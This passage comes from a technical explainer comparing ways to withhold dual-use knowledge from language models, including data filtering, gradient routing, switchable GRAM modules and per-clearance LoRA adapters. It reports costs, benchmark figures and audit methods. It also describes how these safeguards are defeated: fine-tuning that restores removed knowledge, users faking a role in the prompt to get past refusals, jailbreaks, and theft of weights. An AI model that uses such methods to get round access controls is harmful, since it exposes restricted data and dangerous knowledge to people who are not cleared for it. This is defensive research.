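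Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic. This is a problem for least privilege, which would ideally withhold a few dangerous topics and keep the rest of virology available.

Some developers still filter training data for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

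### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A filtered model may give a wrong answer instead of indicating that it can't answer. When Rathi and Radford asked their chat models how adults get botulism, one trained without medical text listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A hospital would also have to train such a model to decline medical questions before letting patients use it.

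Teaching a filtered model to refuse medical questions turned out to be easier than the objection to Casper's proposal would suggest. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with individual words and phrases filtered from its training data then refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with whole documents filtered out did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

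The likely explanation is that a model can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But this doesn't help it distinguish one unfamiliar topic from another. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a provider could not easily have them treat the two subjects differently.

Filtering works less well against tendencies than against knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. These models resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered models, and were more vulnerable to prompts that gave examples of harmful answers. The paper's explanation is that hazardous biology requires precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without special knowledge.

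### What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, which the strong filter used without the classifier, had 98% recall and 44% precision, so it missed one hazardous document in fifty, and more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Shilov and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to the classifier.

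Precision is probably much lower on real training data, because about a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. The strong filter removed about 35 million web documents in the first phase of training, and nobody has counted how many contained anything dangerous.

Even the weak filter, which used a classifier, made odd mistakes. A random sample of what it removed in the second phase included an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also removed a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, and an article on combining antibiotics, all topics a hospital might want its model to know about.

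Losses like these may not appear in general test scores. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology. Discarding text can also make a model worse more generally. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which doesn't study safety, finds that training a language model on unfiltered data sometimes works best.

Removing only medical words and phrases discards less non-medical text than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but they found that only half of the text in those documents was about medicine. The classifier would also leave in many other documents that contained a few medical phrases. For the same loss of medical ability, removing only the words and phrases did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

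Labelling errors still matter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately made some labels wrong, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but the model then becomes somewhat worse at everything. (Some methods that train a subject into a removable module cope better with missing labels.)

### One training run per profile

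A filtered model has a single skill profile, fixed when training begins. Suppose a provider wants five profiles: one with no restricted subjects, one with virology, one with cybersecurity, one with nuclear physics and one with all three. The direct method is to filter the data five ways and train a separate model on each version.

Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took 15,632 processor-hours, or about five days on 128 processors. The table multiplies that figure by the number of profiles. The last column covers five subjects that the provider can include or leave out independently, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

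| | 1 profile | 5 profiles | 32 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours | 15,632 | 78,160 | 500,224 |
| Days on 128 processors | 5 | 25 | 163 |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

Filtering adds less than 1% to these figures. Almost all the cost comes from teaching each model the same grammar, history and arithmetic. That may be affordable for small models, but if one training run cost $100 million, five profiles would cost $500 million. The provider would also have to repeat all five runs for each new generation of the model. A customer who needed a sixth combination would have to wait for another run, whereas an administrator can change the permissions on a calendar in a few seconds.

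Rathi and Radford suggest using less compute by training one filtered model and then teaching copies of it the missing subjects. Filtering has most of its effect early in training. In their experiments, starting to filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add a subject back later with a reasonable amount of compute. If adding one subject to a copy took 5% of a full run, the three profiles with a single subject would need one addition each and the profile with all three subjects would need three. With those six additions, the five profiles would take 1.3 runs instead of five.

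But an attacker with the filtered weights can use the same shortcut. The developer's main advantage is that it already has the removed documents, sorted by subject, while the attacker has to find them. A developer that relies on this advantage should keep the removed documents as secure as the unrestricted model.

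## Training skills into modules that can be switched off

A developer who filters training data needs a complete training run for every skill profile. Training one model on everything, while controlling which weights learn from which text, would take less compute. If only a small group of weights learned from virology papers, the full model should know virology, and deleting that group should leave roughly the model that training without those papers would have produced.

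### Gradient routing

Ordinary training offers no such control. After each prediction, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. Nearly every weight then moves a little, so what the model learns from a paper on viruses is spread throughout the network.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking part of this backward step. Take a training example i and a part v of the network that passes its output to later parts u. The altered gradient at v is

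g_i(v) = Σ_u α_i(v,u) · g_i(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the developer chooses the numbers α for each kind of example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. Setting one to 0 blocks that path, so the weights behind it learn nothing from the example by that route. The model's prediction doesn't change, because α has no effect on the forward calculation. The whole network can therefore help to predict a text on viruses while only the chosen parts learn from it.

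Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train the first half of those numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train the second half. A separate decoder that received only the second half rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08. On the digits 0 to 4, its error was 0.32 and it drew almost the same shape every time. The two halves did not specialise without an added penalty that pushed unused numbers towards zero.

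Their largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "influenza" and "PCR", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons harmed the model's performance on ordinary web text at least as much as on biology papers, so they repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on web text. They then retrained it on two documents from the forget set for WMDP's biology questions. Its loss on similar papers was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. The 0.182 fell only to 0.171 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those papers.

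An attack that uses only two documents is very weak. Cloud and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings, which made it hard to remove one subject without harming others.

### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues stopped the error signal as it passed through the activations, which also changes what earlier layers learn. Their method still let the restricted text update the matrices that write each layer's result back into the network. In Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking, the developer instead calculates all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before updating the weights.

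Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of each layer, 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, for the forget set. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words. They assigned all other weights to the retain set. They then treated the training text in three ways, depending on its label.

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Forget weights only |
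| Labelled as retain | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the retain text teaches the model to work without the forget weights. A modest amount is enough, and one experiment used 10% of the ordinary text as retain text. The last row lets a developer keep documents that a classifier can't label confidently, which a filter would have to accept or discard. After training, the developer sets all the forget weights to zero.

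To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the forget weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the two numbers leakage:

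965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, though, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary biology.

Even here, the method left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was only about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

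### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They labeled the text with Wikipedia's own classifier and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as the forget set. They compared masking against a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less training an unfiltered model would need to predict each subject equally well.

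| Compute penalty (%) | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they used the freed training time to learn it. Masking slows the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6% (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). The 38% in the middle row is more worrying for the hospital, because a model without biology also knows less medicine. The strict filter would do much more harm, though.

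Masking held up well when Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology again. The masked model needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, the same as after strict filtering and about seven times the 13 million needed after RMU. To check whether it relearned slowly only because it was a worse model, they compared it with filtered models from earlier in training that were no better at general knowledge. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had suppressed some of the knowledge without removing it.

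Access control also needs a good unrestricted version, which the method did not produce at first. With the settings used for the table, the model had a penalty of 85% on biology even before anyone zeroed the forget weights. A provider could safely give the restricted version to the public, but a vaccine laboratory would get a model that had hardly learned biology. Shilov and colleagues then loosened the separation by adding more forget neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights. The penalty on biology became 30% before zeroing and 88% after. One training run can therefore produce two usable profiles, but with a weaker restriction.

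### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model keeps an MLP of normal size, the core, and gains one small extra MLP for each restricted subject. For an input h_in, the output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. The switch m_i is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

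The operator chooses which GRAM modules are on, and no prompt wording can turn one on. In the mixture-of-experts design common in large models, a trained router picks modules for each word, so the wording of a prompt can affect the choice. GRAM's switches give the operator a single point of control that an ordinary model lacks, but only over knowledge that is actually inside the module.

Training uses two kinds of batch, a batch being a group of texts that the model processes before its weights move:

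- For a batch on a restricted subject such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with probability p_as.
- For a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and always learns. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a simplified version of the method, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text. In the main experiment, however, the parameter p_as was 0.5, so the general weights were updated on about half of the restricted batches.

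### The compute ratio

Comparing losses directly is misleading, because reducing a loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than reducing it from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject as it learns, and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards gives s(ℓ), the step at which the ordinary model reached a loss of ℓ. The compute ratio of a tested model is then

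s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology is 2.74 at step 4,000 and 2.50 when training ends at step 10,000. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.74, its compute ratio is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. If turning the module on lowers the loss to 2.50, the ratio becomes 1. A ratio above 1 means the tested model predicts the subject better than the ordinary model ever did.

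The ratio doesn't measure how much of a subject the model knows. On the curve in this example, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 2.68, only 7% above the final loss. A model halfway through training may already have learned most of what an attacker wants.

In experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised p_as from 0 to 1. The average ratio on permitted subjects rose from 0.88 to 1.04, because the core could learn from them as well, but the ratio on withheld subjects also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core worked well alone (0.98) but worse when a module was on (0.87), because the modules had not been trained on general text. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without them. Moderate values avoided both problems.

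### Comparison with filtering, LoRA branches and unlearning

The closest alternative to GRAM might be called LoRA branches. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, freezes it, and fine-tunes one LoRA adapter on each restricted subject. Detaching an adapter leaves a base model that was never trained on the restricted text, rather than a general model with all its knowledge intact.

Roland and colleagues first compared the methods on two million artificial children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which were restricted. They trained small models with 26 million parameters, then tried to restore knowledge of the restricted topics by fine-tuning on 128 passages from each. The table gives compute ratios.

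| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 on a withheld topic is close to the 0.78 that filtering gives. Filtering is the right comparison, rather than zero, because a model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of one, since other stories use the same grammar and many of the same words. Entropy maximisation, an unlearning method, stands out in the last column, where a little fine-tuning brought the model almost all the way back to an ordinary one.

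Switching a module off also changed the stories. Given an opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The main test used 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for specialised code. The models trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and only 40 million on each restricted subject. The general text included scientific papers from many other fields, so that a model could not improve on nuclear physics just by learning what a paper looks like. Each module had 49 million parameters.

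Roland and colleagues averaged the results over five profiles, one with every module off and four with a single module on. GRAM and the LoRA branches roughly matched filtering on general text, permitted subjects and withheld subjects, using the compute of one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning on restricted text reversed most of the effect of entropy maximisation, but GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. With its virology module on, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology, so the laboratory in this case would get nearly everything an ordinary model had learned about the subject. This clearly improves on selective gradient masking, whose stricter settings ruined the unrestricted version.

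They also looked at which words became harder to predict. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, turning off virology raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed it on grammatical words. They picked the sentences as illustrations, so these results add only a little support to the averages.

The similarity between GRAM and the LoRA branches is probably partly due to the set-up. LoRA adapters can store only a limited amount, and they had little to learn in this test, which used a single pass through a small set of documents. In a separate test at 100 million parameters, replacing GRAM's small MLPs with LoRA adapters made little difference to its results. The results depended on whether the modules were trained alongside the core from the beginning or afterwards on a frozen base.

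### Sixteen profiles from four modules

Four on/off switches, one for each subject, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles, ranging from every subject off to every subject on. Roland and colleagues point out that a developer would need sixteen filtered training runs to produce the same set.

These combinations are useful only if the modules work together, but with fully labelled data, GRAM never trains with more than one module on at a time. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM predicted virology equally well with only the virology module on and with all four on. Adding four LoRA adapters to the base model made its predictions worse in every category, including general text. The researchers do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine more easily than the adapters.

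The comparison doesn't cover pairs or sets of three. It also measures one subject at a time, but a real customer might need two at once, for example to find security flaws in a nuclear plant's control software. A model that predicts papers in both fields well may still be bad at combining them. If it is good at combining them, the provider has to decide whether someone approved for each subject should automatically be approved for both together.

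Using more modules seems feasible. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text fixed. The ratio stayed near 0.88 for general stories and near 0.9 for permitted topics. For withheld topics it rose modestly but stayed between about 0.65 and 0.74. Twenty switches allow more than a million profiles, which is too many to test one by one.

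### Absorption

All of this assumes that the developer knows each document's subject. Roland and colleagues tested a case where that isn't true by training models of 400 million parameters with the labels removed from half of the text. Filtering and LoRA branches have to treat unlabelled text as general, so the core learns virology from every unlabelled virology paper. GRAM handles an unlabelled batch by turning on all the modules and updating every weight.

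With all the modules off, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA branches, although one might expect its training to spread virology throughout the model. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

Cloud and colleagues had seen the same pattern in smaller models and named the likely cause absorption. It would work like this:

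1. Labelled virology papers train the virology module until it is good at predicting such text.
2. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, the module is on and already predicts much of it correctly.
3. Less error remains, so the core has less to learn from the paper.

Once a module has specialised, it may also receive a larger share of whatever learning still takes place.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that the word "California" could update only one number in the activations of certain layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, whose updates they had not restricted. An older method, DEMix, also gives each subject its own module, but it uses only one module for each text, so unlabelled text about a restricted subject goes entirely to the general module. When any labels were missing, deleting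 DEMix's restricted module had no effect on the model's knowledge of the subject.

Direct evidence for the mechanism is mixed, though the benefit may be real even if the explanation is incomplete. In their bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text moved the forget weights much more, relative to their size, than the retain weights. But the retain weights received updates of nearly the same size from both languages, which is hard to explain if the forget weights absorb most of the Spanish. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used routing after pretraining to confine cheating on tasks to a removable adapter, and found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

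The figure of 0.60 also depends on two conditions. Roland and colleagues got good results only after shrinking each module from 10% of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in unusual wording or another language. A module trained on the documents the classifier caught may be no better at recognising the rest. Roland and colleagues list such errors for further work.

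### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to see whether size affects the results. The training data grew with the models, and restricted text stayed at 1% of the general text. They compared the methods on one profile, with virology on and the other three subjects off.

GRAM and the LoRA branches gave results close to those of filtering at every model size. For all three methods, the ratio on withheld subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on general text and virology stayed near that of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mostly by learning ordinary language, which any text can teach. They think a large model already knows the language, so more of its progress comes from facts that only the restricted papers contain.

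The falling ratio is good news for both filtering and modules, but larger restricted models are still better at the withheld subjects than smaller ones. The ratio falls because the ordinary model in the denominator improves even faster with size. An attacker choosing between two restricted models would probably still prefer the larger one.

The larger models also seemed harder to fine-tune back to the withheld subjects, but the size of the attack explains part of this. Roland and colleagues always used 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of the roughly 2.4 million tokens on each restricted subject in the 50-million-parameter model's training data, but only about 0.2% of the nearly 250 million in the 5-billion-parameter model's. Real attackers wouldn't be limited to a smaller share of the data when the model is larger. The attack was also small compared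 with the 300 million tokens used in the attacks on *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered models, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover part of the knowledge.

At 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, each method had only one training run, so the results include no estimate of chance variation. GRAM's virology result at 5 billion is also too good to fit with the rest, apparently because the training code changed. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so the code processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. In GRAM's smaller runs, the way the code did this weakened the training of the modules, and Roland and colleagues compensated by sampling restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they corrected the code but kept the extra sampling.

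A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Correcting the code raised GRAM's ratio on virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on the withheld subjects (0.70 before, 0.69 after). The anomaly therefore does not suggest that the separation failed. However, the largest model was trained with a different recipe from the others, and the "expected" value that Roland and colleagues show for it on their chart is a guess.

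### From predicting text to doing tasks

The results so far measure only loss, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss usually tracks usefulness, but it can't show whether a model with virology switched off would fail to help somebody plan an experiment. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP and reported only loss, as did Roland and colleagues. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tested filtered models with questions.

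Damage to a neighbouring subject such as medicine might also not show up in the general score, because web pages made up 83% of the training data in the main GRAM test. The 38% penalty on subjects close to biology in the Wikipedia experiment is a reason to measure neighbouring subjects separately.

None of the GRAM models went through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the examples include good answers about viruses and the core learns from them, some virology ends up outside its module. To prevent this, a developer would have to label and route the data in every later round of training too.

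Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. A production version would complicate an already complicated training process, and 5 billion parameters is far below the size of a leading model.

### Who can turn a module on

If the method carried over to a large assistant, the hospital and a vaccine laboratory could use the same model. The hospital's appointment assistant would run with all four modules off, and the laboratory's copy would run with the virology module on. A patient who can only send prompts could not access that module by rephrasing a question, though they could still use whatever the core had learned about viruses from general text. Someone could partly get around the restriction by supplying a virology paper, as they could with a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient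 masking to have the same weakness.

Switching modules off does not protect against a thief who copies the complete model, because the thief gets every module and only has to set the switches to 1. A filtered model stolen from the hospital's provider would contain no such modules. The provider can get much of the same protection by storing the modules separately and never loading them on the machines that answer the hospital's patients. A developer who publishes a model can delete the modules first, and an attacker then has to teach the model the subject again.

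## Adapters that each hold one restricted body of knowledge

Suppose a hospital also wants its staff to be able to ask a model about its clinic letters, billing records and staff files, which no general model has been trained on. If it fine-tunes one model on all three collections, anyone who can query that model may be able to extract the contents of any of them, regardless of the hospital's file permissions. It could instead train a separate LoRA adapter on each collection and attach only the adapters that match the user's clearance.

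Separate adapters are probably the closest thing to permission tokens among the ways of restricting what is in a model's weights. Detaching the billing adapter removes everything the model learned from the billing records, because the base model never trained on them. A user with clearance for two collections could also let an assistant use only one, which is a simple form of attenuation. However, users don't carry tokens, because the hospital's server looks up what each user may access, as with the approvals for cybersecurity models.

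### Choosing an adapter for each question

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, divide an organisation's documents by access category and train an adapter on each part. When a question arrives, the system works in four steps:

1. A small language model turns the question into a vector.
2. A statistical model ranks the adapters by how well the vector matches the documents behind each one.
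3. The system strikes out every adapter that the user may not use.
4. It attaches the highest-ranked adapter that remains.

In the third step, ordinary software reads the user's permissions, so a misleading question can't make the system attach a forbidden adapter. It can still make the ranking choose the wrong permitted adapter, which leads to a worse answer.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access category. The model received the first half of a page from one adapter's training data and had to predict the second half. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations at each step, so lower is better. All four models have about seven billion parameters.

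| Perplexity | Correct adapter | Top-ranked adapter | Average of top two | Correct adapter withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

The ranking put the correct adapter first 69% to 81% of the time. Withholding that adapter made perplexity 4 to 22 times higher than with full access, so users without clearance lost most of the benefit of the training. But in this condition the system attached the next-best adapter instead of none, so the last column doesn't show how well the base model alone would have predicted the pages. The pages were also public, so the base models' pretraining data may have included some of them.

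*AC-LoRA* applies a similar design to company chatbots. It keeps a separate adapter for each restricted dataset, along with embeddings of the documents used to train it. It picks adapters by comparing the question with those embeddings and checking the user's permissions. If several adapters qualify, it uses their similarity scores to merge their outputs. This avoids training a router, but the company has to guard the embeddings as well as the adapters, since an embedding can reveal information about its document.

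### A definition of separation and two ways to audit it

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines what such a system should guarantee. In the paper, a domain is a set of records that all require the same credentials. A response is relevant to the domains a user may access if the model produced it using the weights that training on those domains changed, and otherwise only weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if and only if every response to every user is relevant to the domains that user may access.

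With one adapter per domain, this guarantee follows almost directly from the design, provided that users can't tamper with S_u. The surrounding system therefore keeps S_u inaccessible to users and attaches it to each query after checking the user's credentials. Jayaraman and colleagues want such a guarantee because they don't consider probabilistic protection good enough for access control.

The definition restricts which weights the model uses, but not what the answer reveals. If a billing record names a patient's operation, a user cleared only for billing could learn about the operation, and the response would still count as relevant. The hospital has to deal with such overlaps when it sorts its records, as it would with ordinary files.

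An implementation can also contain mistakes, so Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit. The auditor poses as two users, u and v, who have no domains in common, and sends both sessions the same questions q from u's domains. The system passes if

E[relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v)] ≥ α

where relv scores from 0 to 1 how much a response reflects the given domains, ⊖ is a suitable measure of difference, and α is a threshold. They call the left-hand side the access advantage and measure it in two ways:

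- **The utility gap index** is the difference in answer quality, for example in the share of answers that match the reference word for word.
- **The domain distinguishability index** measures how well the auditor can separate records that the active adapter trained on from records in another domain, using the model's confidence in each. On the main version of this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

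They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on WMDP, two other question sets (GPQA and SimpleQA) and a collection of news articles (RCV1). They divided each dataset into three to ten domains. With one domain active, the distinguishability index averaged between 0.93 and 1.00, depending on the dataset and the auditor's method. The utility gap was smaller, reaching about 0.5 on SimpleQA. For exact answers, they consider a gap above 0.2 enough to conclude that the access control works.

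Meeting that threshold shows that the adapters make a difference, but not that an unauthorised user learns little. If the billing adapter answered 60% of billing questions and the staff adapter answered 35%, the gap would be 0.25 and the system would pass, even though someone without billing clearance could still get about a third of the answers. Both indices are also averages, so they would hardly change if a clerk had misfiled a few staff records among the bills.

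*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) interprets the distinguishability index in the opposite way to Jayaraman and colleagues. It reports values of about 0.61 to 0.65 and treats anything above 0.5 as a privacy weakness, because the index comes from an attack that reveals whether a record was in the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues' interpretation makes more sense for access control, since the active adapter holds only records that the user may read. But a high value also suggests that the adapter has memorised its records closely, which increases the risk from theft.

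### Three collections and a user with clearance for two

Suppose a hospital auditor is cleared to see clinic letters and billing records but not staff files. The auditor asks whether the hospital charged correctly for last month's heart scans. Answering requires knowledge from both permitted collections. The hospital could handle this in four ways.

The system could route the question to one adapter, as AdapterSwap does at its best setting. This requires no extra work, but the model can then use only the information about what the doctors did or the information about what the hospital charged. The second option is to attach both adapters and average their effects on the model's activations. The third is to merge them beforehand into one adapter by averaging the changes they make to the weights. The average of two rank-r adapters can have a rank of up to 2r, so the developer has to compress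 it back to rank r, which loses some information. The last option is to train a new adapter on both collections.

Jayaraman and colleagues compared the last three options for users cleared for two domains. The table gives the utility gap in exact answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Both attached | Merged | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
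| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the low figures in the first two columns to interference between the adapters, which makes the answers worse for the user who has clearance. The figures don't mean that knowledge leaked to other users. Attaching adapters together failed badly beyond two domains. Performance declined more gradually with merging, and joint training still worked well beyond four.

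AdapterSwap had the same problem. For three of its four models, averaging the two top-ranked adapters gave worse predictions than withholding the correct adapter. Roland and colleagues also saw interference when they added four LoRA adapters to one base model.

A better merging rule might help, but nobody seems to have found one for this purpose. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried averaging the directions and sizes of the adapters' changes separately, and it did no better than plain averaging. This is weak evidence, because their merged models answered at most about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is too few to compare the rules well.

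Joint training gives the best answers, but the number of adapters can grow quickly. With n domains there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible clearances, and each domain belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them.

| | Adapters for 3 domains | Adapters for 10 domains | Times each domain's data is used (3 / 10 domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to one, or attach several | 3 | 10 | 1 / 1 |
| Merge for every clearance | 7 | 1,023 | 1 / 1 |
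| Train for every clearance | 7 | 1,023 | 4 / 512 |

Storage is a minor problem. At the rank that Fleshman and colleagues used for the website test, an adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 160 million parameters, so 1,023 of them would take roughly 330 gigabytes. Their own figure, under 0.1% of the base model's parameters, seems too low for that rank. Training is a bigger problem, because the hospital has to repeat some of it whenever the records change. If a patient withdraws a clinic letter, a hospital with one adapter per collection retrains only the adapter for that letter's collection, which Fleshman and colleagues found up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on all the data. With a joint adapter for every clearance, it would have to retrain four of the seven.

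Jayaraman and colleagues point out that real organisations need far fewer combinations than the maximum. For example, a hospital with thirty job descriptions needs at most thirty clearances. A sensible arrangement would be one adapter per collection, plus joint adapters for the few combinations that many people hold.

Very fine divisions may also leave each part with too little text to learn from. *DOMBA* raises this as an objection to training a separate model for each access level. This is less of a problem for adapters because they share a base model that has already learned the language, but the GPQA test had only 360 training questions for three domains.

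### Stating the user's role in the prompt

A developer can avoid managing many adapters by training one set of weights on everything and telling the model who is asking. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues tested this in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), using two imaginary companies with 20 roles each. They put the user's role before every request and trained models of three to eight billion parameters to answer if that role had access and to refuse otherwise. Each model used a single adapter for all roles. Managers also had the access of everyone below them.

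The tests used two sets of requests, an existing collection sorted into roles and a set written by GPT-4.1 mini. Models that wrote full answers wrongly granted 24% to 34% of forbidden requests in the first set and 30% to 50% in the second. Models that only decided whether to allow a request did better, but even the best wrongly granted 18% in the first set and 25% in the second. Answers were about as correct with roles in the prompt (3.93 out of 5) as without (3.90).

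Most models rejected nearly all requests from roles that didn't exist in the company. They had more trouble with garbled role names and with real employees who asked for somebody else's information. Because the role was only text, users could also fake it, for example by writing that they were the chief executive. A model not trained on such tricks resisted 70% of them, and one trained on them resisted 87%. The task was artificially hard because the models had to infer the access rules from examples. Still, opening one forbidden file in five would be unacceptable for a hospital's file server.

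In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues subtly alter each query according to who sent it, and train the model to give sensitive information only when it detects an authorised user's alteration. SudoLM, a different system, also tries to teach a model to control access to the knowledge in its weights, through what its title calls "authorization alignment". In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues studied models that write database queries under rules about which role may read which table or column. They found that refusals improved when a second step checked the query against those rules.

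In all the schemes that rely on a single set of weights, an unauthorised user's request reaches a model that contains the answer, so protection depends on the model refusing to give it and has the weaknesses of refusal training. If the system instead detaches the adapter that holds the restricted records, a jailbreak can succeed completely without exposing them. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that separate adapters for each department might leak less, possibly with some loss of performance.

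### A key that selects an adapter

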